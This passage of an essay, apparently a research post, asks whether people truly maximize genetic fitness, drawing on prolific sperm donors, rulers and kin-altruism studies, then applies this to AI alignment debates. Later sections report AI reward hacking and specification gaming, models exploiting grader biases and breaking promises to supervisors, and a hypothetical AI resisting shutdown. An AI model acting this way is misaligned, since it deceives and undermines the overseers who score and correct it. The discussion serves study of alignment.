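His other remarks are less defensive. In a newspaper interview that Stichting Donorkind quotes, he said it would be great fun if the children and parents eventually got in touch, as in one big family. He posts videos so that his donor children can learn what he thinks and how he has lived. In his videos, he praises life in a tribe of blood relatives who share the same DNA, and he considers it a serious problem that families now have two children or fewer. In court he called himself a "well-known donor plus",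 and *Sperm donor who fathered 550 children calls actions a "whole new concept" in court* (NL Times) reports that he said he had created an environment where all his children could connect with him.

Here, at least, we have someone who says that shared DNA matters to him. But he seems to want a family that knows him. A child who never hears of Meijer adds exactly as much to his IGF as one who watches every video. In the 2010 email he also wrote that he wished for children of his own and that being a donor didn't really fulfil this wish. To someone who cared only about IGF, the two kinds of children would be equally good. (He was reassuring a mother that he would respect her privacy, so he had a reason to write this whether or not it was true.)

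There is little evidence that Meijer gave up much else. He put a great deal of time into donating, but there are no reports that he spent his savings on surrogates or paid women to choose him. Country & Town House's *The Man With 1000 Kids* quotes him describing himself as "super selective" about whom he helped. A fitness maximizer might turn away a woman who would neglect the child, but he would need a good reason, since the child would require almost nothing from him. Progress Educational Trust's *Dutch court orders sperm donor to request clinics destroy sperm* reports that Meijer also said, before the 2023 ruling, that he had had no active advertisements since 2019 and answered only parents who approached him. If so, he stopped using a method that had worked extremely well, although fear of a lawsuit could explain that.

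A strict maximizer with a willing brother would also have recruited him as a donor. Each child the brother fathered would add half as much to Meijer's inclusive fitness as one of Meijer's own, and the brother could have donated at clinics that had excluded Meijer. Nothing suggests that Meijer tried to recruit relatives, though given the talk of a tribe, he might conceivably like the result.

Meijer probably comes closer to optimizing fitness than anyone else discussed here. The evidence is consistent with him partially optimizing for having many biological children who know they are his. It isn't enough to show that he wants IGF itself, and his hobbies and selectiveness suggest that he doesn't strictly maximize either one.

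### Men who can afford to pay

Some very rich men have spent money on having more offspring, which Gwern complained the doctors did not do. Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, wrote on his channel in July 2024 that he had more than 100 biological children in 12 countries. He said that a friend who couldn't have children had asked him to donate sperm about 15 years earlier, that the head of the clinic then urged him to donate more, and that he was proud to have helped relieve a sperm shortage. Later that year, a Moscow clinic advertised that Durov would pay for fertility treatment for women who used his sperm.

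Durov's paying for fertility treatments with his own sperm is what the sperm bank argument leads us to expect from a fitness maximizer, and hardly any other donor does it. But Durov is a billionaire, so paying for some treatments shows only that he cares somewhat about the result. A man who wanted only descendants could have spent his whole fortune on thousands of treatments and surrogates. Durov also wrote that he had stopped donating many years before. His stated aim, to help people who want children, explains the payments at least as well as a wish for IGF does. A better test would be whether he would pay as much for treatments with another healthy man's sperm.

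Surrogacy costs more and puts the children in the father's care. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that Xu Bo, who runs a Chinese video-game company, had told a judge in Los Angeles that he hoped to have about 20 children through American surrogates and that they would one day take over his business. His company has said that he has a little over 100 children born through surrogacy, though a representative said that much of the newspaper's account was untrue.

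If the report is accurate, Xu used the method that Gwern blamed the doctors for neglecting. But he told the court he wanted heirs for his business, and a few would be enough for that. Someone who wanted IGF would use the business to fund more children, and would sell it if that raised more money, whereas someone who wants to keep the business in the family values the children partly as successors. The two aims lead to much the same behaviour at 20 children. The need for successors makes 100 harder to explain, so he may also have wanted a very large family. Neither man is known to have paid for his relatives to have children.

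### A sultan's harem, and the tyrants who didn't bother

Before there were fertility clinics, only a ruler could have hundreds of children. Moulay Ismael, who ruled Morocco from 1672 to 1727, is the usual example. According to a report from 1704, he had 600 sons after 32 years in power. If he had about as many daughters, he had nearly 1,200 children in total.

Some researchers doubted that one man could have so many children, because women are fertile on only a few days of each cycle and can't conceive again while pregnant. Elisabeth Oberzaucher and Karl Grammer tested this in *The Case of Moulay Ismael – Fact or Fantasy?* (2014). In their computer simulation, a man had sex a fixed number of times a day, and each act led to a pregnancy with a probability that depended on where the woman was in her cycle. They tried three models of conception and let him choose partners either from an unlimited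 number of women or from a harem. The simulated man could reach the reported number by having sex about once or one and a half times a day, with a harem of roughly 65 to 110 women.

So the number is possible, although the simulation can't show that the report was true. The result also makes it harder to infer from the number that he was trying to have many children. A man who has sex daily with many women, without contraception, will have hundreds of children whether he wants them or not. Moulay Ismael reportedly had some 500 concubines, several times as many as he needed in the simulation. He could have kept the rest for pleasure or to display his power. Descendants may well have mattered to him too, as they did to most dynasties, but to distinguish that motive from the others, we would need a case where he gave up pleasure or power to have more of them.

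Yudkowsky and Soares observe that most tyrants never tried to use their power to have thousands of children. Many had enough money and enough control over other people to do so, and nobody could have punished them for it. Tekofsky's excuse for the doctors, that they lacked the skill and the system resisted them, can't explain this. Some tyrants may have feared that hundreds of sons would fight over the throne, which can reduce a ruler's fitness. But a fitness maximizer with that fear would more likely have hidden the children or kept them away from court than had only six.

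Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a handful of people may care deeply about propagating their genes, but they suspect that some of those who seem to care want to beat the competition. A competitive man would presumably lose interest if nobody else were counting, while someone who wanted IGF would carry on in secret. Cline did carry on in secret, which is one reason to doubt that he was competing with anybody. But his secrecy isn't evidence that he wanted IGF, because he also needed it to keep his job.

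All these men came to public attention because of how many children they had. The number of children someone has is a poor guide to whether they want fitness, because it also depends on having a clinic, a fortune or a harem. A woman who sells her house to pay for a fourth round of fertility treatment, and then gives the remaining money to her sister for fertility treatment too, may end up with one child and one niece. She has given up far more for her IGF than Durov has, and her efforts included a relative's child. But she may have wanted a baby for herself and one for her sister, rather than wanting to pass on her genes.

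## Help for relatives, and children without DNA

We could test whether a woman who pays for her sister's fertility treatment is trying to pass on her genes by looking at how she treats relatives she doesn't like. A sister she quarrelled with years ago is as closely related to her as one she phones every day. If she wanted only IGF, she would help both equally, provided they could make equally good use of her help.

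A maximizer would weigh her relatives by how closely they were related to her and by what helping them could still achieve. Relatedness is 1/2 to her own child and 1/8 to a first cousin, so an extra child for her cousin would matter a quarter as much to her as an extra child for her own son or daughter. A childless aunt of 60 would get very little help, unless she helped to look after younger relatives. Becoming a parent wouldn't change any of these weights.

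A maximizer would have a good reason to find out who her third cousins are, though few people could name one. If every couple has two children, a person has one sibling, four first cousins, 16 second cousins and 64 third cousins. Relatedness to a third cousin is only 1/128, but one extra child for each of the 64 would add as much to her IGF as one extra child for her sibling.

If we kept adding more distant cousins, we would reach the whole of humanity after about 16 steps, and it might seem that a maximizer should care about strangers in general far more than about her sibling. The mistake is to forget that relatedness is relative to the population average. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives the formula:

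*R* = (*Q* − *Q̄*) / (1 − *Q̄*)

*Q* is the chance that two particular people carry identical copies of a gene, and *Q̄* is the same chance for two random members of the population. If *Q̄* is 20% and *Q* is 60% for siblings, their relatedness is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 1/2. For a random stranger, *Q* equals *Q̄* on average, so relatedness is zero. A maximizer would therefore care about a wide circle of cousins but not about humanity as a whole.

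### Sitting against a wall for a cousin

*Kinship and altruism* (Madsen, Tunney and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people will endure more pain for closer relatives. Participants leaned back against a wall as though sitting on a chair, with their thighs and calves at right angles, for as long as they could. The position becomes much more painful after about 100 seconds. The longer a participant held it, the more money the researchers sent to a relative the participant had named in advance. The relatives were between 16 and 45 years old and did not live with the participant.

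In the first experiment, 24 Oxford students earned 40p for every 20 seconds they kept up the exercise. On different days the money went to themselves, to a parent or sibling, to a relative such as an aunt or nephew (relatedness 1/4), and to a cousin. They held out longest for themselves, then for parents and siblings, then for aunts and nephews. On average they held out as long for cousins as for aunts and nephews, though the men held out longer for cousins.

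In the second experiment, Madsen and colleagues paid 40 London students 70p for every 20 seconds and added a best friend and a children's charity as recipients. The students again tended to endure more for closer relatives, but there was no reliable difference between what they endured for themselves and for a parent or sibling. Zulu participants in South Africa also did more for closer relatives. Effort did not rise in exact proportion to relatedness, which the researchers thought might reflect cultural differences or a measure too crude to detect small distinctions.

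A maximizer's effort needn't be proportional to relatedness either. She would stop when another second reduced her own fitness by more than *r* times what it added to her relative's. If the fitness lost with each further second rose in proportion to the time already spent, she would hold out an eighth as long for a cousin as for herself. If it rose with the square of the time, she would hold out 35% as long. If it rose sharply at 100 seconds, she would stop at about 100 seconds for everyone.

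A more serious problem is that pain can increase without any loss of fitness. A healthy student who endures another minute against a wall will probably not have fewer descendants because of it, while even £1 might help a cousin very slightly. A strict maximizer would therefore have carried on until her legs gave way, whichever relative got the money. Students who gave up sooner for a cousin than for themselves were weighing the cousin's gain against their own discomfort, as we would expect of people who dislike pain and love some relatives more than others.

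Asking people to give up money would be more informative, since money can raise their own fitness as well as a relative's. If a pound raises the fitness of everyone in the family equally, a maximizer would give up £10 for her brother to gain more than £20 or her cousin more than £80.

### Who inherits, and who gets rescued

Money left in a will is no longer of use to the person who leaves it. Madsen and colleagues report that Smith, Kish and Crawford found in 1987 that beneficiaries' shares in industrial societies tend to be roughly proportional to their relatedness to the deceased.

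A maximizer would divide an estate in proportion to relatedness only in special circumstances. If every pound did the same good whoever received it, she would leave everything to her closest relatives. If the benefit grew with the square root of the amount, she would leave a sibling 16 times as much as a cousin, although a sibling is only four times as closely related. She would also consider who could still have children. Given a childless daughter of 55 and a son with a young family, she would leave almost everything to the son, whereas many parents would leave them equal amounts because they want to be fair.

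*Family ties* (2018) notes that exchanges in small communities are particularly common among kin, but that favouring relatives is not by itself evidence of kin selection, because the benefit and the cost in Hamilton's rule matter too. A woman who gives food to her well-fed brother while her cousin's children go hungry favours close kin but may reduce her IGF.

In *Some neo-Darwinian decision rules for altruism*, Burnstein, Crandall and Kitayama (1994) asked people whom they would help in imaginary cases, comparing life-or-death help with everyday favours. When lives were at stake, people chose to help a woman who had not reached menopause over one who had. For everyday favours, they gave less weight to kinship and preferred to help the very young or the very old over people of intermediate age, the sick over the healthy and the poor over the wealthy.

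The choices about rescue fit a concern for fitness, although someone might also save the younger woman because she has more years to lose. The everyday choices are harder to reconcile with maximizing. Carrying a very old man's shopping does nothing for his reproduction, and a maximizer would weigh small favours by the same rule as large ones. A maximizer might help him for the sake of her own reputation, but people also help when nobody is watching, and sympathy explains these everyday choices more simply.

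We should be cautious about all such answers, because saying whom you would save requires no sacrifice. Partly for this reason, Madsen and colleagues made participants endure real pain.

### Relatedness or a shared childhood?

Nobody can see relatedness, so even a maximizer would have to infer it from cues, such as who grew up in the same house or whom her mother nursed. People who are not maximizers might simply become attached to whoever fits those cues. The two behave alike as long as the cues are accurate.

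Pollet, Roberts and Dunbar (2013), in *Going That Extra Mile*, found that people travelled further to see relatives who were more closely related to them. Among distant relatives, relatedness made no difference once the researchers controlled for emotional closeness. But people travelled further for parents, children and siblings than for distant relatives even when emotional closeness was equal.

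So emotional closeness does not explain all the help people give their relatives, but the rest need not come from a concern for genes. A man may visit his mother out of duty even if he feels closer to a cousin. If she has finished having children and is too frail to help with his, the visit does nothing for his IGF, even though they are closely related.

People also extend family feeling to non-relatives. Ackerman, Kenrick and Schaller (2007) asked people how they felt about imagined sexual contact with relatives, friends and strangers. Women treated friends more like relatives than men did. McNamara and Henrich (2016), in *Kin and Kinship Psychology both influence cooperative coordination in Yasawa, Fiji*, write that people often extend the psychology of genetic relatedness to unrelated people through their culture's kinship systems. In some languages, a man calls his father's brother's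 sons his brothers, although his relatedness to them is 1/8, not 1/2.

We can test whether someone cares about relatedness itself by correcting a mistake about it and seeing how they react. Suppose a woman takes a DNA test at 40 and learns that the brother she grew up with is a half-brother, so his relatedness to her is 1/4 rather than 1/2. A maximizer would immediately care half as much about his having children. Most people would be upset by the news but would go on treating him as their brother, much as the young people of the kibbutz went on seeing their companions as siblings although they knew they weren't.

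### Adoption and borrowed eggs

Adoption shows that people can love a child as their own without a genetic connection. Raising a stranger's child adds nothing to the adoptive parents' IGF, and the money and time could have gone to their nieces and nephews. A maximizer who couldn't have children would help her brother raise a third child, or adopt an orphaned niece if she had one.

But many people adopt only after trying to have biological children, and some spend a great deal on fertility treatment first. They may care about genes, but they may also want to experience pregnancy or avoid the long wait for an adoption.

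Egg donation helps to separate these motives. A woman who uses a donor's egg goes through pregnancy and birth to have a child who has none of her genes. If her husband provides the sperm, the child raises his IGF but not hers. She may well have preferred to use her own eggs, so genes may have mattered to her, but she still wanted a baby when she couldn't have a genetic child. An infertile man who cared about IGF would want his brother to be the sperm donor, because the child's relatedness to him would then be 1/4 instead of zero. A man who chose a stranger to avoid the awkwardness of involving his brother would be putting family harmony above his genes.

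The parents of two might also learn that a hospital accidentally swapped their younger child with another baby six years ago. A maximizer would want to exchange the children, or at least to spend her money on her biological child instead. Most parents would be horrified to give up the child they had raised. They would probably also want very much to meet their biological child, which suggests that the biological connection matters to them somewhat, even though their love doesn't depend on it.

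### A concern that began in pregnancy

Tekofsky wrote that pregnancy had made her put the bloodline before herself. A reader of *Deprecated* replied that a maximizer would already have cared about her cousins. The reader's figures of 1/8 for cousins and 1/16 for their children are relative to Tekofsky herself. Relative to her own child, a cousin would matter a quarter as much and a cousin's child an eighth as much.

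To a maximizer, four first cousins would together matter as much as one child. If she lay awake worrying about her baby's fever, she would also lie awake when four of her cousins were equally ill.

Tekofsky could answer that a person may have a real aim without acting on it until something makes it vivid. A man can care about poverty for years and begin to act on it only after visiting a slum. Similarly, she might have realized during pregnancy what she had always valued in the abstract.

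We could test this by looking at whether her other concerns changed. If pregnancy had awakened a wish for IGF, her cousins' children should also have become more important to her, whether or not she knew them well. If it awakened a mother's attachment, her own child would have become much more important to her, while her cousins' children would have mattered about as much as before. Tekofsky describes a bond with her own line and doesn't mention any new interest in cousins.

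A mother who puts her baby's life before her own also does not always maximize her IGF. If she can expect to raise two more children, saving her own life would add more to her fitness than saving the baby's, but many mothers would save the baby anyway.

### Moving the children to silicon

So far we have assumed that people who want biological children want the genes in them. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares asked whether parents care that their children have genomes. He imagined that the children were going to "transition to silicon" and asked whether you would protest that this destroys almost all the value at stake. He expected parents to keep loving them.

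Many people doubt that a person could survive such a move. In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this difficulty by imagining a treatment that leaves the body in place but replaces all the DNA in its cells with different molecular machinery. The treatment makes people immune to every illness and extends their healthy lives, without changing their personalities or causing harmful side effects. Yudkowsky and Soares think many parents would be thrilled for their children to have it. They expect some people to refuse at first, but think that if the treatment proved cheap and reliable, almost everyone would eventually have it.

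They are probably right, since few parents would let a child die of leukaemia to preserve its DNA. But if fitness means copies of DNA, a strict maximizer would refuse the treatment for a child who had not yet reproduced, so a parent who accepted it for a young child would not be a strict maximizer. A strict maximizer would accept it for herself once she had finished having children, since a healthier grandmother can do more for her grandchildren.

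She could still be a partial optimizer. Freedom from all illness is an enormous benefit, and a parent might accept it with some regret about the DNA. To test whether she gives DNA any weight, we would have to make the benefit tiny, such as preventing a single cold. If she would still accept the treatment without hesitation, she doesn't seem to care about DNA. If she refused, even if she was convinced it was safe, she might care about it a little.

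The thought experiment also leaves open whether the new machinery would carry the information in the DNA. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that people may care about passing on some of their traits. A father who is pleased that his daughter has his mother's laugh might not mind which molecule is responsible for it, but he might mind if his grandchildren could not inherit it.

Tekofsky's answer to Soares depends on this distinction. In *Deprecated* she wrote that moving to silicon would be fine but breaking continuity would not. She valued the continuity of an organism that extends over generations, and she thought this relied on the information in the genome. She would presumably accept the treatment if the new machinery preserved that information, and object if it didn't.

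### Which pattern counts as fitness?

In a comment on Soares's post, Alex Turner (TurnTrout) objected that the question about genomes might be irrelevant. He asked whether IGF has to involve genomes, or whether it could be about patterns of information, written "in nucleotides or in binary". Our ancestors always passed on this information by passing on DNA, so the history of selection is compatible with both readings. Turner called this an identifiability problem, meaning that we cannot determine from the evidence which of two descriptions is right.

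A woman who bought every recording of a singer when they came only on vinyl might have wanted the music or the vinyl, and we could find out which by offering her a tape. There is no similar fact to discover about natural selection, because it never had a preference between DNA and silicon. Soares agreed in the same post that evolution cannot want anything.

Turner is right that a parent who accepts silicon children could still be maximizing fitness in some sense of the word. But we can choose one meaning and ask whether people maximize fitness in that sense. Some commenters under Soares's post wanted fitness to include ideas and habits as well as genes, which gives a third possible meaning.

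| What a person leaves behind | DNA only | Genetic information in any material | Genetic information, ideas and habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biological child | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| A child moved to silicon with the information | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts |
| A child moved to silicon without the information | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts in part |
| An adopted child | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts in part |
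| A computer file of the person's genome | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts |

The computer file is a problem for the two broader meanings. A human genome has about 3.2 billion letters. At two bits each, it fits in 0.8 gigabytes, so a 20-terabyte disk could hold 25,000 copies. If copies of the information were all that mattered, a maximizer would buy disks and fill them with its genome. One could require that the information build something that lives and reproduces, but a digital duplicate of oneself might meet that requirement too, and it would carry all the information, whereas a child carries half. A maximizer would then prefer the duplicate to a child, and hardly any parent would agree.

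Counting ideas and habits makes it easier for people to qualify as maximizers but makes the claim much less interesting. A childless teacher with 3,000 pupils might have greater fitness than a parent of ten, and almost any influence over other people would count. Anyone defending the claim would have to say which ideas count, and how much, before looking at what people do.

Turner's objection therefore weakens the argument from silicon but doesn't affect the other evidence. Parents of two who decline to have two more children pass on less DNA and less genetic information, and a man who ignores his third cousins does badly by both measures.

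A few people may care about DNA as such. PashaKamyshev replied to Soares's question that he obviously cared whether his children had genomes. He also said he disliked genetic engineering and didn't believe a person could be uploaded to a computer. Someone who thinks his children would not survive uploading has a reason to refuse it that has nothing to do with genes, so we would need to know what PashaKamyshev thought of the treatment that leaves the body in place.

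Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a few such people, but suspect that others are merely competing and might compete over DNA-free children if these became common. We could tell the two apart by imagining a man of 70 who has more children than anybody he knows, and who learns that a doctor secretly gave all of them the treatment at birth. They are healthy, they take after him, and they have given him 40 grandchildren. If he was competing, he has still won, but if he wanted to pass on his DNA, he would feel that he had no descendants.

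## An AI that cares about people as people care about their genes

Soares asked about children without genomes because he thinks developers might train an AI to promote human good and end up with one that cares about it roughly as much as parents care about DNA.

Soares had set out the argument earlier in 2022, in *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects some team to eventually build an AI that masters fields far outside its training, such as bioengineering, much as people reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. But he thinks its good behaviour won't carry over with its abilities. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they couldn't have worked out how either served their fitness. When people became able to work it out, they went on eating for pleasure and invented condoms. Soares calls the corresponding moment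 for an AI a "sharp left turn".

According to Soares, an AI's abilities carry over to new tasks because accurate thinking helps with very different tasks. But accurate thinking is useful for almost any aim, so nothing similar leads an AI to adopt the aims its developers intended. He imagines a company that trains an AI to let certain characters remove it from video games and to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that giving an AI the right aims is easy. Then the AI becomes far more capable and starts to resist being shut down, because a shutdown would keep it from achieving whatever aims it has.

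Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, also from 2022, uses the human case in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares still rely on it in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The argument has five steps, which need different things from the human case.

| Step | What the human case has to show |
|---|---|
| Selection favoured genes that raised IGF | Nothing about what people want |
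| It produced people with other aims | That people are not strict maximizers |
| Training an AI is similar enough for the same thing to happen | Nothing more about people, but the comparison has to hold |
| As abilities grow, the other aims lead away from the original target | That people's aims lead away from fitness in new circumstances |
| Any remaining concern for the target doesn't protect it | That people's partial concern for fitness would not protect it |

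The parents of two show that selection produced people with aims other than fitness, and they would show this even if they cared a great deal about fitness. If the comparison with training holds, developers should check what an AI wants instead of assuming it wants what they rewarded. We also need the last two steps of the argument to expect a disaster.

Soares says in advance that a model's correct answers to moral questions won't convince him that alignment is easy, because he expects good behaviour before the sharp left turn anyway. He admits that sceptics are therefore likely to remain sceptical until it is too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, but until someone has one, his argument depends heavily on the comparison with humans.

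### Comfort, company and coffee

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares claims that if an AI's objectives included goodness in the way our values include inclusive genetic fitness, the future "would not be particularly good". He reasons that the best options for two similar aims often differ greatly once an agent can choose extreme options.

Suppose an AI provides people with comfort and company. The value of their lives is the square root of the product of the two, so either is worthless without the other. The AI has learned to value something slightly different, the average of the two. A unit of comfort costs 1, a unit of company costs 1.1, and the AI has 100 to spend.

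In training, the AI has to spend between 45 and 55 on comfort and between 45 and 55 on company. It spends 55 on comfort and 45 on company, which gives people 99.5% of the value they would have had from an even split, the best split for them. Later it can divide the money as it likes, so it spends everything on comfort. People's lives are then worth nothing to them, although by the AI's own measure the result is only 5% better than an even split.

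A different mistake would have done little harm. If the AI had learned that people need both comfort and company but weighted them 60% and 40%, it would spend 60 on comfort and 40 on company no matter how much freedom it had. People would still get 98% of the best result.

In a comment on Soares's post, Alex Turner objected that the argument about extremes seems to prove too much. He imagined a copy of himself who also values coffee, at $40 a month, and who still endorses this on reflection. It would be strange, he argued, if the two became badly misaligned as soon as one of them gained a lot of power.

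Turner is right about this case. Coffee takes about 1% of the copy's budget if it has $50,000 a year to spend, and about 0.001% if it has $50 million. The difference between Turner and the copy shrinks as they become more powerful, because the copy wants only a limited amount of coffee and agrees with Turner about everything else.

The copy would have to want as much coffee as possible, and value each extra cup as much as the last, for a small difference to do great harm. It could then spend all the money on coffee even if it gave coffee only slightly more weight than everything else, just as the parent who gave slightly more weight to fitness spent every free hour on it when returns did not diminish. Alternatively, the copy's idea of a good life could leave out something that Turner's includes, as the AI's measure leaves out the need for company.

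Turner's example therefore refutes the general claim that any mismatch grows with power, but it is unlike the relation between people and fitness. Most people value children, love and status, which used to bring fitness and now often don't, rather than IGF plus a few luxuries. An AI that related to human good in the same way would want things that accompanied human good in training, so the objection doesn't refute Soares's narrower claim.

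### Would a little care be enough?

People care about their children, and some care about passing on their traits, so perhaps an AI would care about people a little and leave them something. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the supplement that people have accepted every technology that gave them more of what they liked but reduced their fitness, and that many would accept the treatment that replaces DNA. They expect an AI that was fond of friendliness in this way to invent something that is to friendliness what birth control is to fitness. If it liked grateful conversations, for example, it might generate endless expressions of gratitude with nobody there to feel any.

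They also consider a world with many AIs, a few of which happen to care about people a tiny amount and keep some of them on a small preserve. They expect a far worse outcome, but say that even this one would make building such AIs a very bad plan.

Whether such a future is poor depends partly on what we compare it with. One commenter under Soares's post imagined a spacefaring civilization in which a conservative minority still lives in human bodies that run on something like DNA. This minority could far outnumber today's population, so human genes would do very well on a measure like Cannell's population score. Someone replied that a billionth of a billionth of the good we could have had is practically nothing. Both can be right. If one trillionth of the universe's resources supported ten billion happy people, almost all the possible value would be lost, but most people alive now would be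 delighted.

This comparison helps only if the AI cares a little about people themselves. If it cares a little about something that resembled human good in training, it might leave no people at all.

Cannell argues that evolution succeeded with humans. A reader asked him to suppose that a single superintelligent AI cared about human welfare as much as a randomly chosen person cares about having as many descendants as possible. Cannell did not count this as a success, because the chance of disaster would be fairly high. He expects many AIs to share power instead. If each is slightly aligned with humanity and their other aims conflict, he thinks those aims will cancel out and leave the concern for humanity. But if their developers all reward similar things, the AIs may share the same mistaken aim, which would not cancel out.

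Soares mentions another common hope, that an AI would become fair and cooperative because it would have to deal with other intelligent beings who treat it better if they can trust it. Similar pressures may have made people this way. He calls this hope wishful thinking that misunderstands where human niceness comes from, but he leaves the argument for another time.

### Was fitness ever the target?

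Kaj Sotala disputes the claim that selection optimized people for IGF at all. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), he argues that selection favours particular traits, and that the favoured traits keep changing. When soot blackened English cities, dark moths hid from birds better than light ones and became more common. When the air cleared, light moths became more common again. Some bacteria make a poison and its antidote. Once they have killed their rivals, making the poison wastes energy, so selection removes it and then the antidote. Bacteria that make the poison then have an advantage again.

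On Sotala's view, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait. He imagines a breeder who likes light moths and lets all the light ones breed, along with three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. The gene variant for lightness leaves 45 copies for each earlier copy, and the variant for darkness leaves 32.5. The breeder is selecting for lightness, and it would be odd to say he is selecting for fitness.

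If Sotala is right, we should compare what people want with the traits that selection favoured. He finds that they largely agree, because selection gave people desires to have sex, have children and look after them, and people still have these desires. He adds that people limited their families long before modern contraception, partly by infanticide, and that foragers had smaller families than farmers. (The Ache, foragers who had more than eight children per woman, are an exception.) He concludes that the human case may even be weak evidence that an AI will keep the aims its training favoured, especially since developers can reward the same thing throughout training.

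When a commenter defended the analogy, Sotala accepted a weak version of the argument, in which an agent in new circumstances may change its behaviour by some unknown amount. He rejected the strong version, in which the human record shows that an AI's behaviour will by default change catastrophically.

The commenter answered that the weak version is enough for the argument. Some drives, such as the urge to blink, almost entirely determine what a person does. With others, such as curiosity and the fear of death, people have to work out how to act on them, so new knowledge can change their behaviour abruptly. People have always feared disease, but until recently nobody could set out to eradicate one. An AI with unchanged drives could likewise start doing things its developers had never seen.

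Sotala replied that people in the distant past would have understood the wish to eradicate a disease, and might have cheered the doctors. He thought that if an AI applied its old values to new situations in such a recognizable way, people would generally be happy with the result.

He seems right that human history doesn't show that catastrophe is the default. But a familiar motive can still have terrible effects on others. A farmer who clears a forest to feed his children has a motive his ancestors would have shared, but he still kills the animals living there.

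If he is right about constant rewards, they might also produce an AI that aims at good grades, because developers can't reward human good directly. They can only reward what their grading methods detect.

### Brains that start again

Pope thinks that selection could shape people's values only indirectly, but that training has much more control over an AI's values. The usual training method, gradient descent, calculates how small changes to the numbers inside a network would affect its score and adjusts them to improve it, so it acts on whatever in the network does the thinking and valuing. Pope adds that an AI will presumably have a concept of human values during training, whereas our ancestors had no concept of IGF.

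James Payor replied that gradient descent, like natural selection, favors results regardless of how a system gets them. It has no separate module for values to adjust, and makes whichever small changes improve the score. He expected this to leave a mess like the one evolution left in people. As possible evidence, he pointed out that language models easily learn to fill gaps in a text if developers train them to do so from the start, but are difficult to retrain to do it later.

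Payor is right that reaching the values doesn't guarantee getting them right. But Pope has identified a real difference, because developers can correct a network's responses thousands of times, while selection can't correct what a person learns during that person's lifetime.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope also explains why human abilities grew so suddenly. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while natural selection makes only one per generation. For most of history, nearly everything people learned was lost when they died, until culture let them pass more of it on. Even if people pass on only one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. Pope sees no such untapped resource in AI training, because developers put most of their computing power into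 one large model rather than spreading it over millions of small ones that they soon delete.

He still thinks AI abilities could grow quickly, for example if AIs help with AI research. But he expects a smaller jump than culture produced, and more chances to test methods of controlling AIs along the way.

Pope also argues that each person's brain learns afresh in the modern world, so ancestral and modern humans are more like two separate training runs than like a single AI that developers train in one environment and release into another. This explains learned aims well, such as a wish to become a dentist, but it is less convincing for the taste for sugar. Natural selection produced that taste in a world without ice-cream shops, and children inherit it before they have learned anything about the modern world.

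Steven Byrnes's *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), a review of the debate, compares Soares's view with the opposite claim, that alignment carries over further than capabilities. Byrnes traces part of the disagreement to how much autonomy and supervision each side assumes the AI will have. Developers who check an AI's work can correct a bad habit before it spreads, but they may never see the habits of an AI that works and learns alone for months. Humans are closer to the second case, since nobody was there to correct them when they started using contraception. Byrnes finds reasons for both reassurance and concern in an improved version of the analogy. He is mostly pessimistic in the end, though he suggests some approaches that might work.

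Further selection might eventually give people a stronger wish for descendants, as Tekofsky predicted. But a powerful AI might not get further training, as another commenter on Soares's post noted.

### What trained models aim at

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and a grader, such as a test program or another model, scores the attempt. Training then strengthens whatever led to a high score, much as natural selection spreads genes that lead to more offspring. So we can ask whether models want high scores or only the things that led to them in training.

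Some systems clearly pursue proxies. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent whose trainers rewarded it for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

Other cases are ambiguous. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built tasks in which a model can score highly by doing something nobody intended. All the models tested did so at non-negligible rates in most of eight settings, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least. A model might do this to get a high score or, as Højmark and colleagues point out, because it has picked up a habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about the grader.

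We can distinguish these by telling a model about a new way to please the grader, as we would tell a man who seems to want descendants about sperm banks. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, researchers taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models, which score answers during training, have certain biases, and trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit. The 52 behaviours, trained and untrained, had in common only that the model believed reward models scored them highly. Anthropic later reproduced the result with Llama 3.3 70B. Both models readily switched to new methods, which hardly any sperm donor does. But the researchers trained them to do this, so the experiments show only that training can produce such an aim.

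Højmark and colleagues looked for it in a more ordinary training run. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a run that trained its abilities and included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version further on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's texts, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing repeated operations in a program, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. In the other copy's texts, these preferences are reversed.

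The *grader gap* is how much more often the first copy writes list comprehensions than the second. A model that always obeys the grader scores 100 points, one that always obeys the other authority scores −100, and one that ignores both scores 0. The authorities' opposite preferences matter because a model might otherwise write list comprehensions believing that the user wants them too.

The gap tended to grow from earlier to later versions. It stayed small when the articles set two other authorities against each other, with no grader involved. The later version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

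To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b that another organisation had trained to cheat on tasks. That version's gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. In a separate demonstration, a late version of a model was asked for a random odd number, found a stray note about a grader that rewards even numbers, and answered 4.

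*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a similar trend, in which a model came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions as training went on.

These results don't show that the models want reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader only to protect another aim, for example by avoiding changes to itself. The o3 versions also had no safety training, so they may differ considerably from the models people use.

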